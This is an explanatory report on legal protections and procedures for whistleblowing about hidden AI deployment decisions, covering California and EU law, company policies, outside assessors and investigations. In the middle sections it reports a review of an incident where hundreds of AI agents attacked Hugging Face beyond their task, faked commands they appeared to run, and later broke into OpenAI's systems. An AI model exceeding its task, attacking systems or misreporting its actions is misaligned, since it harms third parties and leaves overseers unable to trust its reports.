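The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside assessors or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

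If the company retaliates, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees.

Legal analysts have found the protection narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that "covered employee" could mean anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that courts may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The danger must also meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law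 protects reports of a substantial danger even to one person. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed who is eligible for protection.

LawAI thinks SB 53 greatly increased the number of safety problems that employees can report, mainly because it turned companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Breaking such a promise is now a legal violation, and California already protected employees who report violations.

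### When the danger has ended

Employees often learn of a hidden decision long after it was made. SB 53's clause on danger covers activities that "pose" a danger, in the present tense, so it probably does not protect a report about a test that ended last year without harm. An employee could argue that a habit of skipping reviews is a continuing activity, and the California Legislature did tell courts to interpret the act liberally. But the employee would still have to connect the habit to a catastrophic risk, which would be difficult for most skipped reviews.

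The clause on violations is more useful because it covers a developer that "has violated" SB 53, however long ago, and applies even where there is no danger. If a large developer's framework required a review and the company skipped it, the employee can report that breach years later. But a decision made before the act took effect in January 2026 could not have violated it. A decision is also not a breach if the framework allowed it, and OpenAI's framework allows leadership to act without its advisory group.

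Employees who are not "covered" can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports information that they have reasonable cause to believe discloses a violation of law, including SB 53. They may report to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to an employee with authority to investigate. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that the law protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation, as a manager who skipped the review would.

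Section 1102.5 does not protect a report of a danger that breaks no law, and it does not cover contractors. The table shows how both laws apply to a large developer.

| What the employee reports | Does SB 53's danger clause protect it? | Does SB 53's violation clause or section 1102.5 protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A review skipped in 2026 that the framework required, for a test that is over | Probably not | Yes |
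| The same omission in 2025 | Probably not | Only if it broke another law |
| A false statement in 2026 that the 2025 review took place | Probably not | Yes, if the statement was material |
| A decision that the framework let leadership make alone | Only if it still poses a catastrophic risk | No |
| A continuing habit of skipping required reviews | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Yes |

Luskin suggests that employees who are fired might also sue for wrongful discharge, which California's courts allow when a firing violates public policy. That claim does not depend on SB 53's definitions.

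### Reporting inside the company

The company can correct a problem faster than anyone else, and may have an innocent explanation for it. A written report to the company also makes it hard for executives to claim later that they didn't know. If the report reaches the board, it can count as a warning that directors have a duty to act on.

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must send the reporter monthly updates on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. LawAI notes that the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief, which is a higher standard than good faith. An employee with an honest but poorly founded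 suspicion may therefore use the channel, yet have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

OpenAI's January 2026 policy is broader than the law in several respects. It covers contractors and other outside workers as well as employees, and accepts concerns about safety even if nobody has broken a law. Staff can report anonymously through a service called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI states that it cannot obtain data from the service that would identify them. The policy prohibits retaliation for reports made in good faith and lets staff go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

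How an employee labels a skipped review affects how OpenAI handles the report. The company's policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an "AI Safety Concern". The compliance team discusses these concerns with experts and may pass them to the advisory group or the board's safety committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An intentional violation of the company's AI safety policies is "Misconduct", which an investigator examines by gathering documents and interviewing people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. An employee who believes that a manager knowingly bypassed review should therefore report it as misconduct.

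In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's 2026 update followed similar steps by Anthropic, according to The Information. Anthropic had already promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if the report concerned the officer in charge, in its October 2024 safety policy. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, which goes further than anything in OpenAI's policy. xAI's 2025 risk framework offers protection to employees who tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", a phrase that would exclude most past decisions. Google's code of conduct bans retaliation for reporting possible violations of the code, but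 it is a general document for all staff.

Internal reports can fail because they reach the people who made the decision, who may delete records or find out who complained. Anonymity offers little protection if only a few people knew about the decision. An employee can reduce these risks by reporting to someone outside the chain of command and asking in the report that the company preserve the relevant logs and chats.

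Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. He claims that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his requests for safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. He also argues that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He probably argues this because he lost his job before SB 53 took effect, and under California's general law a danger alone is not enough. No court has tested his account, and the companies did not immediately comment.

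### Talking to outside assessors

The three dismissals at OpenAI suggest that confiding in an outside assessor can be risky for staff, even if the company invited the assessor in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

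OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing people for raising concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, that their former colleagues could only guess what was allowed if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now cost people their jobs.

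Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the messages and the policies. The legal position is clearer. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists a private assessor as a recipient of protected disclosures, so unless the employee also told someone on those lists, the company might never have to prove that it had another reason for the firing. Anyone who works with an assessor should get written instructions about what they may share.

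### Going to an authority

An authority can demand documents that an employee could not safely copy. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, runs a whistleblower hotline. Reports from covered employees are confidential on much the same terms as companies' incident reports.

The authority may do little with the report. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that no federal agency has established responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee is a much greater threat to a large developer, because it can lead to damages and questioning under oath.

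European law is better suited to hidden decisions. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches, or attempts to conceal them, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, shareholders and people who help the reporter. The employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. If it punishes the reporter, it must prove that the punishment was justified on other grounds.

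Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials send questions back. Engineers in California can use the tool too, but they might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer. What they report must be a breach of the act, such as a misleading risk report on a model. A skipped internal review might not be a breach on its own.

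American securities law helps if the company misled investors. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the commission about a possible violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. If the information leads to penalties above $1 million, the whistleblower can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the commission now brings fewer cases under the rule, and its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act protects people only once they have reported to the commission, so an employee who has told only a manager has to rely on other laws.

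In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill written for AI workers. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without SB 53's threshold of 50 victims. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, the bill had not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee.

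That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of getting a vote. A draft called the Great American AI Act has its own version of the protections. In October three members of the House introduced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, as Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). Until one of these passes, an employee outside California and New York may have no protection for reporting a dangerous but lawful decision.

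### Going to the press

Journalists brought the Indian test and Meta's chatbot rules to public attention. An article can reach everyone the company hid the decision from, and no official has to agree to act. However, SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not list journalists among the permitted recipients, and a company may fire or sue an employee for breaking a valid confidentiality agreement. The EU directive protects going public only in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time, the public faces imminent danger, or officials would probably let someone destroy the evidence.

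A reporter's promise of anonymity does not prevent the company from looking for the source. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI built with access to internal messages, emails and documents. OpenAI gave it news articles so it could work out who had seen the leaked information. Press reports revealed the tool in February 2026. In 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). Aschenbrenner later said he had only sent a planning document on safety to three outside researchers for comment.

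The best collection of cases is AIWI's *Case Studies*. The group found more than 70 cases at AI and technology companies and had published 22 by March 2026, 6 about named people and 16 from anonymous sources. Four of the six named cases began with an internal complaint. Not all of these people suffered for it. Shane Jones, who warned in 2024 about harmful pictures from a Microsoft image generator, still worked at Microsoft, and the company had changed the product.

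Most of the anonymous sources between March 2025 and February 2026 went to the press. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. An anonymous Meta employee was the source for the story about the chatbot rules, after which 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

AIWI reports that every named case had some impact on the company, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an impact, and almost any case that becomes public brings some scrutiny. The collection omits confidential reports to regulators and complaints that a company quietly resolved or suppressed, so it cannot show which reporting route works best. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their stories but did not contact the companies. Some entries, such as the one on delays to a data-centre project, are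 hardly whistleblowing about safety. The summary attributes six anonymous cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the list contains seven and six.

### The employers' case

According to The Information, AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. During AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for disclosures to the press, because an engineer with a good complaint about one review may hand over a document that also describes how to train the model. It is much weaker for reports to a lawyer or a regulator, who have duties of confidentiality.

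Employers also argue that one employee rarely sees the whole decision. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, notes that a whistleblower may have a valid concern but not know about competing considerations. OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike came from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate. The argument is fair for judgements about risk, on which informed people often disagree. Whether a required review took place before deployment is a simpler question, which the company can usually answer with one dated document.

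Leaks can also make executives more secretive. If they expect to read every argument in the newspaper, they may let fewer people see test results, and then fewer people can object. Sudden firings can also reduce objections by making staff afraid to speak. A company that wants to keep its disputes private has good reason to run an internal channel that employees trust, and Debevoise warns clients that slow answers make people more likely to take their complaints outside.

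### An engineer who learns of last year's test

In the invented test of Model K, a partner gave the public in one country access to an unreleased model from 2 to 16 December. Suppose this was in 2026 and the developer is a large company in California. In March 2027, with the test over and nobody hurt, an engineer who maintains the developer's access logs notices that the partner's users had the model a week before the review body met.

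The employee first reads the company's published framework. If it requires a review before anyone outside the company uses a model, the company has probably broken SB 53. If it requires one only before "deployment", the company could answer that the test was mainly an evaluation, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. She needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and a lawyer can tell her whether she has it.

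The lawyer will probably advise her not to describe the test as a danger, because it is over and abusive replies from a chatbot were never a catastrophic risk. It is also doubtful whether someone who maintains logs is a covered employee. She should instead report a violation of law, because section 1102.5 protects such reports whatever her job is.

She then writes to the compliance team: "The partner's users had build 212 from 2 December. The review body first discussed it on 9 December. Our framework requires a review first, and I have found no exception. Was there one?" She says where the logs are and asks the company to preserve them. She does not accuse the vice-president who approved the test, because she does not know what he was told. She signs the report because few people read those logs and her name would be easy to guess. A signed report also makes it easier to prove later that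 the company knew who had complained.

The company might reply within a month with an exception that the chief executive signed on 1 December. She should check that the framework allowed the exception and ask whether the board was informed. She may have found a poor decision rather than an unlawful one. If the company doesn't answer or tells her to drop the matter, she can report it to the attorney general through the hotline. Going to the press at this point would be a bad choice, because she would give up her legal protection to publicise a danger that has passed.

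If the company fires her in May, the dated report and the short time between the report and the firing would help her show that the report contributed to the decision to fire her. She generally has one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner and should not let that time run out while she waits for the company to finish its investigation.

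## Investigating a hidden decision and disclosing it late

When an engineer's question or a director's request for minutes reveals a hidden decision to others in the company, someone has to preserve the records, stop any remaining danger, choose an investigator and set the scope of the investigation. The company must also notify those entitled to know, publish what it can, and correct statements that relied on the earlier account. These tasks overlap, and some legal deadlines run from the day the company learns the facts, so the first notices may be due before the investigation has properly begun.

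### The first day

People who took no part in the decision should copy the evidence before anyone questions those who did. They need to copy the access logs, the review body's minutes, the relevant emails and chats, and the exact version of the model. They should also turn off automatic deletion and remove the approver's power to edit these records.

Even a short delay in copying records can leave doubts about tampering that nobody can settle later. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI copied the main store of the agents' messages on 20 July. The agents had gained administrator rights on the computers running that store by 19 July, so they could have changed it before it was copied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, outside researchers who reviewed the breach, thought this unlikely but could not rule it out (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning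 and collaboration*, 2026). The same doubt could arise about the record of an approval if a manager had administrator rights over it before investigators made a copy.

If the system is still running, the company should save its logs and settings before switching it off. Most of the agent transcripts in the Hugging Face review were missing some activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. If the deployment ended long ago, it is more urgent to list everything else the same person approved under the same authority, because another unreviewed system may be in use today.

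### Choosing an investigator and setting the scope

Internal audit can probably handle a single missed review if it harmed nobody and nobody lied about it. An outside law firm is a better choice if a senior executive took part or the company told an authority something false. Lawyers know how to interview people and reconstruct who knew what, but the company needs technical researchers to judge whether a model behaved dangerously. A serious case may need both. The investigators should report to independent directors and agree in writing, before anyone knows the findings, on what the company will publish. OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's review of Sam Altman's dismissal.

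In the invented case of Model K, a partner's users had the model a week before the review body met. A reasonable scope would cover these questions:

- When did the partner's users first get access, and to which build?
- Who approved it, under what authority, and who knew that the review had not taken place?
- What has the company since told its board, the authorities and the public about the test?
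- Has anyone made the same exception for another deployment?

Management will be most tempted to omit the last two questions, because the answers could reveal several bad decisions instead of one. The investigation should cover the period up to the present, since people often misdescribe a decision long after making it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face review is the most detailed public example of outsiders investigating an AI company's incident. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spent six days on site in total. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

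The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and requested data from the company. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts the investigators already had. This brought the collection to about 1,300. To check how complete it was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

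Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run.

The review covered 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI chose. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies. It also did not assess whether the safeguards OpenAI had switched off would have prevented the attack, although the researchers thought the safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Readers therefore learned much about what the agents did, but not who had approved running them without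 those safeguards or whether anyone had objected, which would be the main questions in an investigation of a hidden decision.

OpenAI wrote the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He found the outside review far more revealing.

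The outside researchers were not fully independent, though. OpenAI supplied their evidence and could redact anything that was not already public. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. METR also acknowledges that the researchers knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

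Some of these concerns have decent answers. OpenAI gave the researchers more data and time when they asked, and the researchers published the terms of their work. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Their findings were unflattering to OpenAI, even though it had given them access.

Some readers also objected that the method would fail against a model seriously trying to deceive its investigators. The researchers had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. Three people could not have read the material in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. There is usually much less evidence about a single approval, so a human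 investigator can and should read it.

### Standing access and control over publication

An assessor who already works inside a company can start sooner than one who must first negotiate access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them.

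This is an improvement on the terms under which METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out those older terms. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, though it redacted nothing.

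The new terms protect METR's conclusions better than its evidence. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic could hardly give the same reason for redacting the date of a missing safety review, because that date would not help anyone build a model.

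In September, Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-like access, but the arrangements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to examine whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, later said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

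The limits on talking to staff matter most for hidden decisions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India from a remark in a hallway. An assessor who heard such a remark today would have to find the document behind it or ask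 the company for confirmation before publishing it.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. One of Transluce's terms is also very useful because it gives the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and lets Transluce take concerns to the committee directly.

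| Arrangement | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face review, 2026 | Three researchers, six days on site | Researchers wrote the report; OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can redact |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo publishes; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
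| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and evaluations | Transluce publishes, but nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Still to be defined | Not covered by the published deadlines |

The accord is a set of commitments that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made to the US government in September 2026. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as self-regulation, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, a news site, calling it nonbinding. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set up independent committees to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*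 (2026), nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor. OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If they do fulfil it, the deadline may add little at OpenAI.

Most of these assessors study models, so a company that wants them to look for hidden decisions must add approvals to their scope and give them the deployment logs and the review body's minutes.

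### Cruise and the video that regulators did not fully see

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, reported a crash promptly but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit the woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

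The next day Cruise employees briefed the mayor's office, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). None of them mentioned the dragging. They played a video instead, but poor internet connections interrupted it at several meetings. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and out of what it told journalists.

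Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. In its report to the boards of Cruise and General Motors, published in January 2024, the firm found that more than a hundred employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that employees had meant to deceive regulators. They had intended to show the full video and let regulators see for themselves what had happened.

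The authorities punished Cruise anyway:

| Authority | Reason | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Safety, and misrepresenting information about it | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Withholding the information for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | A false report intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred |

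The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the concealment was probably only part of the reason.

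AI developers don't need a similar permit to release a model in California, so they have less to lose, but they could easily repeat Cruise's failure. A company could send a regulator 400 pages of records with the missing review mentioned only on page 312, and later claim it had disclosed everything. To avoid this, the sender should state the worst known fact in the first paragraph of the covering letter and ask the recipient to confirm that they have read it.

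### When concealment becomes a crime

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security after an older breach. Sullivan did not tell the commission about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later.

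In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing of a federal felony and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal he argued, among other things, that the agreements had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) and upheld both convictions.

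An ordinary hidden approval lacks much of what made Sullivan's conduct criminal. Skipping a company's own review is not a felony, so concealing it is not misprision. The kind of obstruction Sullivan committed requires a federal proceeding, and staying silent when nobody is investigating is usually not a crime. The legal risk is much greater once an agency starts asking questions or someone falsifies a document. The federal law against falsifying records can apply even before an investigation opens, if the person falsified the record in anticipation of one. A manager who backdates an approval form because regulators may soon call could therefore be in more serious legal trouble than the manager who skipped the review.

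Individuals also face this risk. Uber reached an agreement with prosecutors in 2022, admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach, and avoided prosecution, but Sullivan was prosecuted.

### Whether owning up preserves trust

Psychologists use "stealing thunder" to mean revealing damaging information about yourself before an opponent does. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), with 257 students in a mock criminal trial and 148 in a civil one. Damaging evidence did less harm when a side's own lawyer raised it first, apparently because jurors found that side more credible.

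The effect also appears when organisations disclose. In *Softening the Blow* (2014), Bob Fennis and Wolfgang Stroebe compared companies that revealed bad news themselves with companies exposed by someone else. Across three experiments, participants rated the self-disclosing companies more favourably on measures such as trustworthiness. The benefit was larger for companies that started with a poor reputation, which might encourage an AI company that the public already distrusts to disclose first.

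But participants in such experiments typically read a short account of an unfamiliar company and give their opinions minutes later. Real companies face journalists who keep investigating and rivals who question their motives. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003) that the benefit of disclosing first disappeared when the other side told jurors about the tactic. A company that discloses a year late, or the night before a newspaper article, makes it easy for critics to call the disclosure a tactic.

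The experiments also compare disclosing first with being exposed, but executives may expect that nobody will ever find out. Suppose exposure would cost a company $100 million in lost business and coming forward would cost $60 million. If the executives care only about money, they will stay silent whenever they think the chance of exposure is below 60%. They may well think it is that low when only four people know about an approval. A company's self-interest is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to disclose.

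In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when an internal investigation found the hospital at fault. They still defended care they considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Allen Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. After the change, new claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the hospitals' average monthly liability costs fell by about 59%.

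The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, so the programme may have caused only part of the improvement. In a 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals, Kachalia and other colleagues used comparison hospitals. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them. This result is weaker than Michigan's, but it is still evidence against the fear that admitting errors will lead to many more lawsuits.

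Neither study measured whether patients trusted the hospitals more. Hospitals also deal with an injured person they can identify, whereas a skipped AI review may have harmed nobody or exposed thousands of people to a small risk. The Michigan approach fits an incident like the one on DseWiki much better than it fits a skipped review. OpenAI could have contacted the site's host, explained what its agents had done and offered to pay for the cleanup. The Michigan approach gives little guidance on whether to publish an approval that affected no identifiable person.

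### Publishing early or publishing in full

The best argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. If Wijk and colleagues had published after their first visit, they would have relied on 285 transcripts instead of about 1,300. Until their third visit, they wrongly thought a name that appeared throughout the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. One of their AI assistants also left a large amount of data out of a chart in an early draft.

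A company that waits for a complete account before disclosing can always find another question to answer. Meanwhile, directors approve new deployments and customers sign contracts relying on the company's earlier account. If a journalist publishes first, the company loses whatever credit it might have gained by coming forward.

An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by publishing in stages. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026), and published its technical report on 26 August. A first notice can be short, provided that it identifies its gaps, for example by stating "We do not yet know who was told." By contrast, Cruise's employees knew what was missing from its early statements, but readers did not.

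How soon a company should publish depends on who can still act on the information. If users are still in danger, they need a warning the same day. If the deployment has ended and harmed nobody, the company can reasonably take a few weeks to establish the facts, as long as the board and any authority entitled to be notified already know. It should set a date for publishing the full account in advance and let the independent directors, not the executives involved, decide on any extension.

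### What a late disclosure must contain

Readers of a late disclosure already have one reason to distrust the company, so they need facts that they or someone else can check. The full account should contain at least:

- what the company deployed, to whom, and on which dates
- the rule that required a review, and when the review took place, if it did
- who approved the deployment, by position if not by name, and under what authority
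- when the company first learned of the problem, who knew, and why it did not disclose it sooner
- any known harm, and how the company looked for it
- whether it searched for similar decisions, where it searched and how many it found
- who investigated, who paid them, what they could not examine and what the company redacted
- each earlier statement that was wrong, with the correction

The date the company first knew needs particular care, because companies tend to count from the day their investigation finished, which understates how long they stayed silent. In the case of Model K, someone knew on 1 December 2026, because the approval form recorded that the review body had not been told, so an account that began with the engineer's email in March 2027 would leave out three months.

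A checkable notice about that test might begin: "From 2 to 16 December 2026, a partner offered Model K to up to 20,000 adults in one country. Our rules required a safety review first. The vice-president for products approved the test on 1 December, knowing that this review had not happened. The review body first discussed the test on 9 December." An outside assessor could check the dates against the access logs and the minutes, and publicly confirm that they match. If the company had sent the assessor a cryptographic hash of the decision record when the decision was made, the assessor could also confirm that nobody had rewritten the record since.

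Corrections should go to everyone who received the old account. For Model K, that could include the board, the partner, the European Commission's AI Office and readers of the system card, as well as anyone who counted the test as a reviewed deployment when estimating later risks. The company should correct the system card in place, date the change and keep the old wording available. Quietly replacing the text would hide that the earlier statement was false.

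Some corrections concern a judgement more than a fact. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low. METR also thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had not hidden a decision, and informed people could disagree about the evidence. In such a case, the company can keep its original judgement, add the assessor's view, and state whether it would still approve the same deployment.
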